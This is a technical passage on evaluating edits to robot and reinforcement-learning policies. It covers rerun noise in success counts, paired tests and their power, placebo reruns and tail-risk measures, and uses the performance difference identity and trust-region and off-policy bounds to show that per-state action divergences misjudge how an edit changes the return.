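The cube edit was also meant to leave other tasks alone, so Abbas and Seraj tested it on 15 of them. Two improved, and none of the other 13 changed significantly. The largest apparent loss was in placing a box of butter on a box of raisins, where successes fell from 14 of 16 to 10 of 16, with four regressions and no repairs. They then reran the *unedited* policy on the same 16 seeds, and it succeeded on only 8. With six regressions and no repairs between the two unedited runs, McNemar's test gives $p=0.031$, which is significant by the usual threshold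 even though the policy had not changed.

### Why identical weights give different outcomes

Other reruns varied almost as much or more. Two runs of one edited policy ended differently in 18 of 64 pairs (28%). In a companion study by Abbas and Seraj, three reruns of an unedited policy on a stacking task changed between 45% and 58% of outcomes.

Some of this variation can come from the policy's own random numbers. Sheng and colleagues also worked with π0.5. Without any intervention, three runs from the same start disagreed on 39–60% of starts, depending on the task. When they fixed the policy's random numbers as well as the scene, all three runs agreed on each of 100 starts. They left the policy's randomness in for their main tests because a robot in use has it too. When testing an edit, fixing the random numbers prevents an episode in which every action stays the same from showing up as a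 regression, if the simulator is deterministic.

Many simulators can give different results even when every seed is fixed. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fixed every seed and rolled a simulated ball into a stack of 27 cubes. In Isaac Lab, which runs on the simulator that Abbas and Seraj used, the cubes' final positions differed by about 4.2 cm on average between copies of the scene running side by side, but repeating the whole batch gave the same result. It would therefore make sense in Isaac Lab to give a starting state the same place in the batch for both agents. Results from MuJoCo Warp differed both within a batch and between batches, while Genesis and MJX showed no variation. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and collisions magnify the difference. The benchmark left out camera images, which can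 add further differences, such as the slightly altered colour values that Zhang, Wang and Lin found in their test of edited word embeddings.

Physical robots also give varying results when the same policy is retested. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports retests of trained policies for a low-cost robot arm on the same ten placements. After a success, the same policy succeeded again in 39 of 56 cases, and after a failure it succeeded in 23 of 44. An edit that did nothing would therefore have appeared to repair 52% of failures and turn 30% of successes into failures.

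Chance alone can produce such rates. Suppose the unedited parcel robot has an 85% chance of success on every delivery, whatever the starting state, and each outcome is independent of the others. If it repeated the same deliveries, it would on average complete 85% of those that failed in the first run and fail 15% of those that succeeded. About a quarter of the outcomes would change with no change to the robot.

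### The edit with 37 repairs and 37 regressions

Abbas and Seraj changed a single weight in π0.5 to make the gripper close more readily. On recorded inputs, the edit raised the number of "close" commands from 674 to 781 out of 1,440. In closed loop, over seven tasks, the edited and unedited policies each succeeded in 117 of 240 episodes, because the edit turned 37 failures into successes and 37 successes into failures.

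The outcome changed in 74 pairs, or 31%, about the same share as when Abbas and Seraj reran policies without changing them. All 74 changes may therefore be noise, and the edit may have done nothing that mattered. If the edit caused them, it repaired 30% of the old failures and broke 32% of the old successes. That would be a large effect on the robot's behaviour, with the damage hidden by an unchanged average. The four counts are not enough to tell whether the edit caused the changes. To find out, the editor has to rerun the unedited agent from the same starts and see how many outcomes change anyway.

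In the companion study, successes on a stacking task rose from 23 to 36 out of 64 ($p=0.024$) after the threshold at which the gripper closes was lowered from 0.5 to 0.4. However, the unedited policy's score also moved from 26 to 35 between two runs. When the same shift was built into the weights and tested again on stacking, the edited and unedited policies both scored 27.

Sheng and colleagues make the rerun a standard part of the test and call it a placebo. They left π0.5's weights alone and added a small network that takes over for 40 steps when the arm stalls. On a hammer task, the network rescued 63.5% of failed episodes, but a plain rerun rescued 43.2%, so only about 20 percentage points were due to the network. The regression rate was 29.1% with the network, lower than the rerun's 36.8%. On a QR-code rotation task, the network rescued 40.7% of failures and the rerun 43.3%.

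The placebo corrects the two rates but doesn't alter the net change, because rerunning an unchanged agent neither helps nor harms on average. The help raised success by 13.5 points on the hammer task and had no detectable effect on the other task. An editor needs the placebo to claim that an edit repaired or broke particular episodes, but not to judge whether the average return changed.

### How small a change the test can detect

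A test's *power* is the probability that it will detect a real change of a given size. For paired episodes, power depends on the number of pairs $n$ and on the share $q$ of pairs in which the outcomes differ. The smallest change that a test at the 0.05 level detects with 80% power is roughly

$$\delta\approx(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

With $q=0.3$, which is close to the noise that Abbas and Seraj measured, this gives:

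| Number of pairs | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate change in success rate that the test can detect, in percentage points | 27 | 19 | 14 | 10 |

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, gives a similar figure, 57 pairs for a 20-point difference. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many pairs. The same formula gives about 940 pairs for a 5-point change, or about 310 if tighter control of the random numbers lowers $q$ to 0.1.

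Sample size matters more for judging locality than for judging repairs. The cube edit raised success by 62 points, which even a small test would have shown. But most of the 13 tasks without a significant change had 32 pairs or fewer, so a finding of "no detectable harm" could easily have missed a fall of 20 points.

A better way to support a claim of locality is to set a margin in advance and require the whole interval for the change to lie inside it. Sheng and colleagues call two policies equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. The gripper edit would fail this test even though its two totals were identical, because with 240 pairs and that much noise, the 90% interval extends about 5.9 points on either side of zero.

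It is tempting to save episodes by looking at the $p$-value after every pair and stopping once it drops below 0.05, but this produces far more than 5% false alarms. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, offer a test that permits early stopping. It keeps a running number that starts at 1, and after each pair multiplies it by

$$1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$$

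where $r$ is each policy's score between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a stake, also between 0 and 1, chosen from the earlier pairs only. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the number has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop as soon as it does. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer episodes than tests of fixed size. To look for harm from an edit, one swaps the two policies.

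### Intervals for success rates and returns

For a single success rate, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends the Wilson interval, which never extends below 0% or above 100% and keeps a sensible width when every trial succeeds. Ten successes in ten trials give an interval from 72% to 100%. Ten is also the most common number of trials per task or condition among the surveyed papers that report it for real robots. Reducing the uncertainty to 10 percentage points either way takes about 100 trials in the worst case.

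Returns that are not simply 0 or 1 need a different interval. The editor subtracts the old agent's return from the edited agent's return in each pair, and averages these differences $d_i$. With $s_d$ as their standard deviation, the usual 95% interval is

$$\bar d\pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $t$ is about 2.26 for ten pairs and approaches 1.96 for many. The formula assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. The bootstrap avoids this assumption. It draws $n$ pairs at random from the data, with repeats allowed, computes their average, and does this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default, and the $t$ interval if a plot of the data shows that it is suitable. A more recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also calls the bootstrap often more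 robust.

Neither method can make up for a rare failure that is missing from the data. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a learning algorithm does very badly in about 5% of training runs. The sample of ten runs contained no bad ones, which happens 60% of the time at that rate, and four of the intervals computed from it missed the true average. Similarly, the edited policy had no repairs on the butter task, so no bootstrap sample could contain one. The resulting interval ran from −50 to −6 points and seemed to prove harm, but the exact McNemar test gave $p=0.12$.

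Testing many tasks makes false alarms more likely. With 13 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one can be as high as 49%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for the number of comparisons, but in a locality test the stricter thresholds also make real damage easier to miss. I would be reluctant to count a task as safe merely because its loss stopped being significant after a correction.

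 A more useful response to a suspicious loss is to run more episodes of that task.

All of these intervals describe one edited agent. Showing that an editing *method* is local requires several separately trained agents, because training depends on chance. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated safety tasks, the 95% interval for an algorithm's final score shrank from about 90% of the mean with two training runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, three runs happened to have such similar scores that their interval was narrower than the one from 20 runs.

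### Average return, success rate and worst episodes

Success rates are easy to understand, but they measure only the final outcome. Snyder and colleagues note that a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. Scoring partial progress distinguishes the two and can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case from their work in which 18 trials with graded scores established a gap that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scores.

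A discounted return also depends on speed. After the cube edit, successful episodes lasted 300 steps on average instead of 412. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a success at step 300 is worth 0.74 and one at step 412 is worth 0.66. The success rate doesn't reflect this speedup, and it wouldn't reflect a slowdown if every delivery were still on time.

An average can also stay the same while the worst episodes get worse. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study agents that must keep their average safety cost, such as the number of steps spent in a hazard, below 25 per episode. In their example, a policy has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 100. One trained agent they tested had an average cost of 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes.

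The average over the worst tenth is a form of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For returns, the editor sorts the $n$ episodes from the lowest return $G_{(1)}$ upwards and averages the first tenth:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n/10}G_{(i)}$$

With 100 episodes, the average return of the worst tenth rests on only ten of them. Bourigault, Ji and Zimmer (2026) warn in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that an accurate estimate can take many costly runs. The measure is also useless for a pass-or-fail task if the agent fails more than 10% of the time both before and after the edit, because the worst tenth then consists entirely of failures and its average return is zero both times. A dropped parcel and a collision with a person both score zero, so the editor can tell them apart only by recording how each episode failed.

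### Counting failures by cause

An early example of such a record comes from Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*. They edited an agent that played CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to dodge enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The edits were meant to do damage. The researchers believed they had found the directions in the network's activations that stood for particular obstacles, and they tested this by making the agent blind to them. For a direction $v$, they multiplied the weights of the following layer by

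$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the activations that points along $v$ and leaves the rest. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the character had hit:

| Share of levels failed | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
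| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The overall failure rate of the first edited agent rose from 0.7% to 13%. The breakdown shows that nearly all of the increase came from buzzsaws, though the overall rate alone would look like general damage. Hilton and colleagues concluded that neither edit had a measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. This is less clear for the second edit, since the number of levels in which the agent collided with an enemy moving *right* rose from 12 to 97. Hilton and colleagues note that enemies can turn round, so the agent may have failed to see some of them while they were still moving left.

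When the original agent ran on levels with invisible buzzsaws, it failed 32.2% of them because of buzzsaws. The edit therefore had only about 39% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible, so the agent evidently had other ways to detect them.

Abbas and Seraj used event logs in a similar way to check that their cube edit worked for the intended reason. In 75 of the 81 repaired episodes, the unedited policy had dropped the cube outside the bowl. The edited policy still dropped it in 15 of those 75, but picked it up again and finished the task. They would have classed these 15 episodes as failures of the edit if they had counted only mistakes, and would have missed that the policy still dropped the cube if they had counted only successes.

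## How action changes in single states add up to a change in return

An edit affects the return only through the decisions it changes. The performance difference identity is an exact formula that adds up the effects of those decisions on the return. It explains how a change in one state out of twenty can lose a fifth of the successes while a much bigger change in the other nineteen loses none.

### The performance difference identity

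The cost of one changed decision is the Q-gap, which assumes that the old agent makes every later decision. With $\pi$ for the old policy and $\pi'$ for the edited one, it is

$$g(s)=V^\pi(s)-\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

At the junction by the lifts, this gives the earlier loss of $0.3\cdot0.9-0.3\cdot0.4=0.15$. If the edited agent chooses a better action than the old one, the Q-gap is negative.

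To get from single decisions to a whole episode, suppose the edited robot makes the first $k$ decisions of a delivery and the old robot then takes over. Call the average return of such a mixed run $J_k$. With $k=0$, the old robot does everything, and with $k=T$, the length of the episode, the edited robot does. Now compare the run that hands over after $k$ decisions with the run that hands over one decision later. In both, the edited robot made the first $k$ decisions, so both reach the same states equally often. In both, the old robot finishes the job. They differ only in who makes the decision in between, so the difference in return is the average Q-gap in the state $s_k$ that the edited robot has reached by then:

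$$J_k-J_{k+1}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[g(s_k)\right]$$

Adding these differences for every $k$ makes all the mixed runs cancel, which leaves only the old robot and the edited one:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}g(s_t)\right]=-\sum_s n^{\pi'}(s)\,g(s)$$

Here $n^{\pi'}(s)$ is the average number of times per episode that the edited agent visits state $s$. The change in return is therefore minus the sum of the Q-gaps over the states the edited agent visits. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the identity in its discounted form, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard (1960).

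With discounting, a loss at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^t$ as much:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[g(s_t)\right]=-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,g(s)$$

The weights $d^{\pi'}(s)$ add up to 1, so they give an average Q-gap, which the factor in front converts to a total. If $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is 100, so an average Q-gap of 0.001 lowers the return by 0.1. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives this form in the same way, by replacing one decision at a time.

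The handover also explains why the Q-values come from the old agent and the visits from the edited one. The edited agent chooses every action before the changed decision, so its policy determines which states come up. The old agent finishes the episode after that decision, so its Q-values give the expected return. The handover can also run in the other direction, with the old agent starting and the edited agent finishing. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* uses this version, which takes the visits from the old agent and the Q-values from the edited one. Both versions are exact. The sum can be badly wrong if the visits and Q-values both come from the old agent, though an editor would probably prefer this because it requires no runs of the edited agent.

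### Which decision pays for a failure

The identity assigns a loss to the decision that led to it, wherever the episode later goes wrong. Suppose an edit sends the parcel robot right at the junction, and the robot then gets lost in a corridor where it acts exactly as the old robot would have. The Q-gap is zero everywhere in that corridor, so the whole loss appears at the junction. The junction is therefore the place to repair, even though a record of where deliveries fail would point to the corridor.

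An editor can also split the sum into target states and all others:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=-\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{target}}n^{\pi'}(s)\,g(s)\;-\sum_{s\,\notin\,\text{target}}n^{\pi'}(s)\,g(s)$$

If an edit for glass doors raises the delivery rate by 8 percentage points, that may be a gain of 10 points at the doors and a loss of 2 elsewhere. The sum over the states away from the doors gives a precise meaning to "local" when it is judged by results. But gains in some of those states can offset losses in others, so it is worth adding up the positive and negative Q-gaps separately.

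Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) note in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that the return therefore cannot fall if, in every state, the edited agent's choice is on average at least as good as the old agent's, meaning that no state has a positive Q-gap. Few edits to a large network will meet this condition exactly, and checking it requires good estimates of the Q-values, which are often hard to get.

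### Two edits to a twenty-step task

Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to reach its goal and can take one of two actions at each step. For the first 19 steps, both actions take it to the same place. At the last step, the safe action takes it to the goal, for a return of 1, and the other makes it fall, for a return of 0. In each of the first 19 states, the old agent takes one action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. In the last state, it takes the safe action with probability 0.99.

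Edit A lowers the 0.99 probability to 0.80 and changes nothing else. Edit B leaves the last state unchanged but swaps the two action probabilities in each of the other 19, so the action the robot used to take one time in ten is now the one it takes nine times in ten.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| States changed | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Mean KL, old to edited | 0.009 | 1.67 |
| Mean total variation | 0.0095 | 0.76 |
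| Same top action | 100% | 5% |
| Sum of Q-gaps | 0.19 | 0 |
| Return before and after | 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

For Edit A, the KL divergence in the last state is $0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.80}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.20}=0.181$, and averaging over 20 states reduces it to 0.009. The robot passes through the last state once per episode, and the Q-gap there, $0.19\cdot1-0.19\cdot0=0.19$, accounts for the entire loss. For Edit B, the KL divergence is 1.76 in each changed state, but the two actions have the same Q-value there, so every Q-gap is zero.

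Every per-state measure in the table therefore ranks the two edits in the wrong order. Edit B's mean KL is about 185 times Edit A's, and someone who accepted any edit with at least 95% agreement would accept Edit A and reject Edit B.

The example assumes that the agents draw their actions at random. If they always took the more likely action, Edit A would not reduce the return, so the agent has to choose actions in a test the same way it will in use.

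A rule that training methods use to keep changes small can also miss a drop from 0.99 to 0.80. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two numbers to criticise PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method for training language models. PPO stops rewarding a change once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This drop gives a ratio of 0.808, which is inside the range. Raising a rare word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, though hardly any probability has moved. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio with an estimate of the total variation or the KL divergence. That would detect the 0.19 change in Edit A, but it would also give 0.8 in each of the 19 states where Edit B does no harm. A better divergence measures the change in the actions more accurately, but it doesn't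 measure whether the change matters.

### Two harmless changes that are ruinous together

In the twenty-step task, the old and edited agents visit the same 20 states, so using either agent's visits gives the same result. This may not hold in a task with a fork, where an edit can change which states the agent visits.

The old agent goes left at the fork with probability 0.99, and going left always earns a return of 1. Going right leads to a second decision, where the old agent chooses correctly with probability 0.99. A correct choice there also earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0. After the edit, the agent goes right at the fork with probability 0.99 and chooses correctly at the second decision with probability 0.10.

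At the fork, the Q-values are 1 for left and 0.99 for right, because the old agent copes well on the right-hand path. The Q-gap is $0.98\cdot0.01=0.0098$. At the second decision, it is $0.99-0.10=0.89$. The results depend on whose visits weight these two numbers:

| | Visits to the second decision | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent's visits | 0.01 | $0.0098+0.01\cdot0.89=0.019$ |
| Edited agent's visits | 0.99 | $0.0098+0.99\cdot0.89=0.891$ |

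The true return falls from 0.9999 to 0.109, a loss of 0.891. The loss predicted from the old agent's visits is too small by a factor of almost 50. The mirror-image version of the identity, which combines the old agent's visits with the edited agent's Q-values, also gives the right answer here. Those Q-values are 1 for left and 0.10 for right, so this version shifts nearly all of the loss to the fork.

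Either change alone would have done little harm. If only the fork had changed, the robot would have gone right but usually acted correctly there, for a loss of 0.0098. If only the second decision had changed, the robot would have acted badly in a place it almost never reaches, for a loss of 0.0089. Together these losses make up the 0.019 in the table. The remaining 0.872 of the loss is the product of the extra probability of going right, 0.98, and the extra probability of a mistake there, 0.89. Two edits can therefore each pass a test against the original agent and still cause a large loss together, so the second should be tested on the agent that already contains the first.

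Weakening the edit shows when old visits are good enough. Suppose the agent follows the edited policy with probability $\alpha$ at each decision and the old policy otherwise. The loss is then

$$0.0187\,\alpha+0.8722\,\alpha^2$$

The first term is the prediction from old visits. For a very weak edit, it is much larger than the $\alpha^2$ term. Kakade and Langford proved that, in general, the change in return for small $\alpha$ is proportional to the average advantage over the states the old policy visits. But $\alpha$ may have to be very small for the prediction to be accurate. At $\alpha=0.1$, the predicted loss is 0.0019 and the actual loss is 0.0106, more than five times as much. Even at $\alpha=0.01$, the prediction is about a third too low.

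If the loss predicted from the old agent's state visits is large, the edit probably needs more work. A small predicted loss is weak evidence of safety unless the editor also knows that the edited agent will mostly stay in states the old agent visited.

### How large a Q-gap can be

A Q-gap is at most the total variation in that state times the *Q-spread*, the difference between the best and the worst action's Q-value. To see why, subtract the lowest Q-value in the state from all the others. This doesn't change the Q-gap, because the differences $\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)$ add up to zero. Every action's value now lies between zero and the Q-spread, $\Delta_Q(s)$. The actions that lose probability lose $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)$ in total, so they can contribute at most $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\,\Delta_Q(s)$ to the gap. The actions that gain probability can only reduce it. The same argument with the two policies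 swapped limits the gain from an improvement, so

$$|g(s)|\le D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\,\Delta_Q(s)$$

With only two actions, the two sides of the bound are equal. At the junction, $0.3\cdot0.5$ gives the Q-gap of 0.15. With three or more actions, the bound can be too high. If two corridors lead to the right desk and a third to a locked door, moving probability between the two good corridors does not reduce the return, but the locked door still makes the Q-spread large.

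Inserting the bound into the identity gives a limit on the change in return:

$$|J(\pi')-J(\pi)|\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t)\,\Delta_Q(s_t)\right]$$

The formula gives 0.19 for Edit A and zero for Edit B, both exactly right. It multiplies total variation by Q-spread in each state before adding up the results. Averaging the two separately would not be enough. Under Edit B, the average total variation is 0.76 and the average Q-spread is 0.05, but only the last state has any Q-spread and the edit doesn't change that state, so the product is zero in every state.

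An editor who has only KL divergences can use Pinsker's inequality, which gives $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s)/2}$ as an upper bound on the total variation. In the last state of Edit A, the bound is 0.30, while the total variation is 0.19. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inequality is tight when the two policies differ evenly across the options and loose when the difference is concentrated on a few of them. When the KL divergence exceeds 2, the bound is useless because it is above 1, the maximum total variation.

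An average KL divergence gives a still weaker guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) combines Pinsker's inequality with the fact that the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. For Edit A, the mean KL of 0.009 guarantees only that the mean total variation is at most 0.067. Over 20 steps, that allows a total of 1.35. The agent can lose at most 0.99, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible loss.

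### A guarantee from old logs alone

There is one useful limit that needs neither Q-values nor runs of the edited agent. Suppose the two agents share their random numbers, as in the earlier explanation of total variation. They start in the same state and stay together until the first time they choose different actions. That first difference must happen in a state on the old agent's route. In each such state, the chance of a difference is the total variation there, so the chance that the agents ever part is at most the sum along the route. If returns lie between 0 and 1, then

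$$|J(\pi')-J(\pi)|\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t)\right]$$

The average is over the *old* agent's episodes. The limit holds however badly the edited agent acts in places the old one never reached, because the formula already treats any departure from the old route as a total loss. At the fork, the sum is $0.98+0.01\cdot0.89=0.989$, which is a valid limit on the true loss of 0.891. Qi and colleagues derive a related bound for language models, in which the error of the prediction from old visits is at most four times the same sum, multiplied by the largest possible reward.

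This is the strongest argument for judging an edit by its action changes, since a small enough sum guarantees a small loss in return. But to guarantee that an edit lowers success by at most one percentage point on a 50-step delivery, the mean total variation must be no more than 0.0002. The edit that sent the robot right at the junction and changed nothing else on the route had a mean of 0.018, which adds up to 0.9 over 50 steps, while the actual loss was 0.45. For Edit B, the sum is 15.2, which is too large to limit the loss, although the edit is harmless.

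### The trust-region bound

The best-known bound in this area comes from Schulman and colleagues, who wanted to know how far a training method can move a policy in one update without making it worse. Let $L$ be the return one would predict from the old agent's visits:

$$L=J(\pi)-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,g(s)$$

Let $\alpha$ now stand for the largest total variation in any state, and $\epsilon$ for the size of the largest advantage of any action in any state. Then

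$$J(\pi')\ge L-\frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

The last term covers the error from using the old visits. *FERPO* (2026) explains why it contains the square of the policy change. Using the old visits causes an error only if the edited agent reaches different states and also acts differently there. Each effect is at most proportional to $\alpha$, and the penalty is their product, which gives the $\alpha^2$. The missing loss in the fork is also a product, $0.98\cdot0.89$.

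The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ grows with the square of the number of steps that matter. For an undiscounted episode of $T$ steps with a return between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues give the corresponding penalty as $2T(T-1)\alpha^2$. By step $t$, the probability that the two agents have already chosen different actions is at most $(t-1)\alpha$, so their distributions over states at that step differ by at most the same amount. The average advantage of the edited agent's choice in any state is at most $2\alpha$. Multiplying these two bounds, with a factor of 2 for the comparison of averages, and summing over all the steps gives the penalty.

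For Edit B, $\alpha=0.8$ and $T=20$, so the penalty is $2\cdot20\cdot19\cdot0.64\approx486$. For Edit A, it is about 27. The return can't change by more than 1, so the bound is useless for both edits. It also gives Edit B a penalty 18 times as large as Edit A's, even though Edit B doesn't change the return at all. This happens because the bound combines two worst cases from different states. The largest advantage in the task, 0.99 in size, is for falling at the last step, where Edit B changes nothing. The largest total variation is in the first 19 states, where every advantage is zero. Multiplying total variation by Q-spread in each state separately avoids the problem.

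Language models have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. For a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, Li and colleagues calculate that the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 when the maximum reward is 1. Their improved bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 if the total variations are also known. Even these errors are larger than the maximum reward, so the improved bounds still guarantee nothing in this example.

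The bound can still serve its original purpose, which is to guide training. Schulman and colleagues noted that a training method with the full penalty would take very small steps. They replaced the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence over the old agent's visited states, which worked about as well in their experiments as a limit on the maximum. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), on training language models, still starts from the same bound. But training consists of many small updates, and the agent collects new experience along the way, so a bad update shows up in the next batch of episodes. An edit is a single step that is meant to be large in its target states. I don't think a KL limit that works for training updates helps an editor much in judging whether that step is safe.

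### Estimating the return from old logs

There is one question about the return on which the divergence has a direct bearing: whether an editor can estimate the edited agent's return from the old agent's recorded episodes. The standard method is *importance weighting*. It multiplies the return $G_i$ of each recorded episode by how much likelier the edited agent was to choose the same actions:

$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}G_i\prod_{t}\frac{\pi'(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}$$

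The estimate is right on average, provided that the old agent has some chance of taking any action the edited agent might take. But each weight is a product of many ratios, so the weights vary enormously. An estimate from $n$ recorded episodes is roughly as reliable as one from $n/m$ new episodes, where $m$ is the mean squared weight.

For Edit B, each of the 19 changed steps contributes a factor of $0.1^2/0.9+0.9^2/0.1\approx8.1$, so the mean squared weight is about $8.1^{19}$, or roughly $10^{17}$. In a typical recorded episode, the old agent took its usual action at 17 of the 19 steps, so the weight is about $5\cdot10^{-15}$. The huge weights needed to bring the average up to the right value occur only in extremely rare episodes, in which the old agent took its unusual action at almost every step. An estimate from 1,000 recorded episodes will almost certainly be below 0.001, although the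 true return is 0.99.

Summed over an episode, the KL divergence from the old agent to the edited one is minus the average logarithm of the weight. Edit B's total of 33.4 corresponds to a typical weight of $e^{-33.4}$, or about $3\cdot10^{-15}$. When the divergence is this large, the old logs contain little information about the edited agent's return, but the return isn't necessarily low.

Edit A, the harmful one, is easy to evaluate this way. Every successful episode gets a weight of $0.80/0.99=0.808$, and every fall contributes zero whatever its weight. The estimate is therefore 0.808 times the old success rate. With 1,000 recorded episodes, its standard error is about 0.0025, compared with about 0.013 from running the edited agent 1,000 times. In this task, the old logs thus give a more precise estimate than new runs for Edit A, but they are useless for evaluating the harmless edit.

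Edit B's return also becomes easy to estimate if one leaves out the states where the choice of action makes no difference. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) calls these "lift states", after riding in a lift. In a lift state, every action has the same reward and leads to the same next states, so the paper drops the ratios for such states from the product. For Edit B, this removes all 19 changed ratios and leaves a weight of 1, so the estimate is the old agent's average return.

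In a simulation of a 17-position line where lifts carry the agent most of the way to one end or the other, ordinary importance weighting had a mean squared error of 0.30 with 1,000 episodes. Leaving the lift states out of the weighting reduced the error to 0.003. Lengthening the line made the ordinary method much less accurate but hardly affected the method that drops states. The gains were much smaller in a taxi simulation, where dropping states made the basic method slightly worse at two of the four episode lengths tested. The method finds states to drop by building a model of the task from the logs and looking for states where all the estimated Q-values are nearly equal. It therefore depends on knowing the Q-spread, which an editor also needs to limit the Q-gaps.

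*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) also avoids long products, by weighting each recorded state by how much more often the edited agent visits it. Edit B doesn't change the visited states, so all of these weights would be 1. In the taxi simulation with the longest episodes, Bossens and Thomas measured a mean squared error of 232 for this method and 8,234 for importance weighting. The method did poorly on the line with the lifts, where its error was in the hundreds, because it assumes that visits settle into a steady pattern, which doesn't happen in a short walk to one end. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) showed that for episodes of limited length, such alternatives don't always have a lower variance than the plain product.

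### Comparing visited states instead of actions

One could also directly compare the states that the original and edited agents visit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for this in a related problem, where an agent trains on an imperfect reward and should not stray too far from a trusted policy. In one task, a simulated controller gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the imperfect reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained controller's actions looked similar to the trusted policy's, since it gave only slightly less insulin at any given moment. Over time, these small differences took typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions during training gave a score on the true reward of −73.4 at best, no better than the trusted policy's −72.6. Penalising differences in visited states and the actions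 taken there raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. The paper also proves that almost no form of penalty on action differences can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, whereas a penalty on differences in visits can. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because its action doesn't lead to any further states.

At the fork, this comparison would immediately show a large change, since visits to the right-hand path rise from 1% to 99%. It would show no difference for Edit B if it covered only states. Its advantage over comparing returns is that two agents that visit the same states and take the same actions there equally often earn the same average return under *any* reward that depends on states and actions, including one that counts things the designer forgot. However, someone has to run the edited agent to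 see where it goes, and camera images rarely repeat exactly, so estimating the difference requires training an additional network. A change in visited states also doesn't prove harm, since the parcel robot visits different states whenever it switches between two equally long corridors.

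## Finding the states where a change would be costly

The performance difference identity weights each changed action by its Q-values, and recorded states usually come without them. Measuring Q-values in every state is rarely affordable. The practical task is therefore to find the *critical states*, the ones with a large Q-spread, and to spend most of the testing there. An editor can choose between five methods:

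| Method | What it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Q-values from a critic | A network trained to estimate them | One pass through the network per state | Errors for actions the agent rarely tried |
| Use the policy's confidence | Action probabilities | Almost nothing | An agent can be confident where nothing is at stake |
| Try each action from a saved state | A simulator that can restore states | Many partial episodes per state | Small losses take too many runs to measure |
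| Replace actions in random sets of states | A simulator and a pass mark | Thousands of episodes | The ranking depends on the replacement action |
| Train a network to pick out telling moments | Recorded episodes with their returns | Thousands of episodes and a training run | A moment can reveal the result without affecting it |
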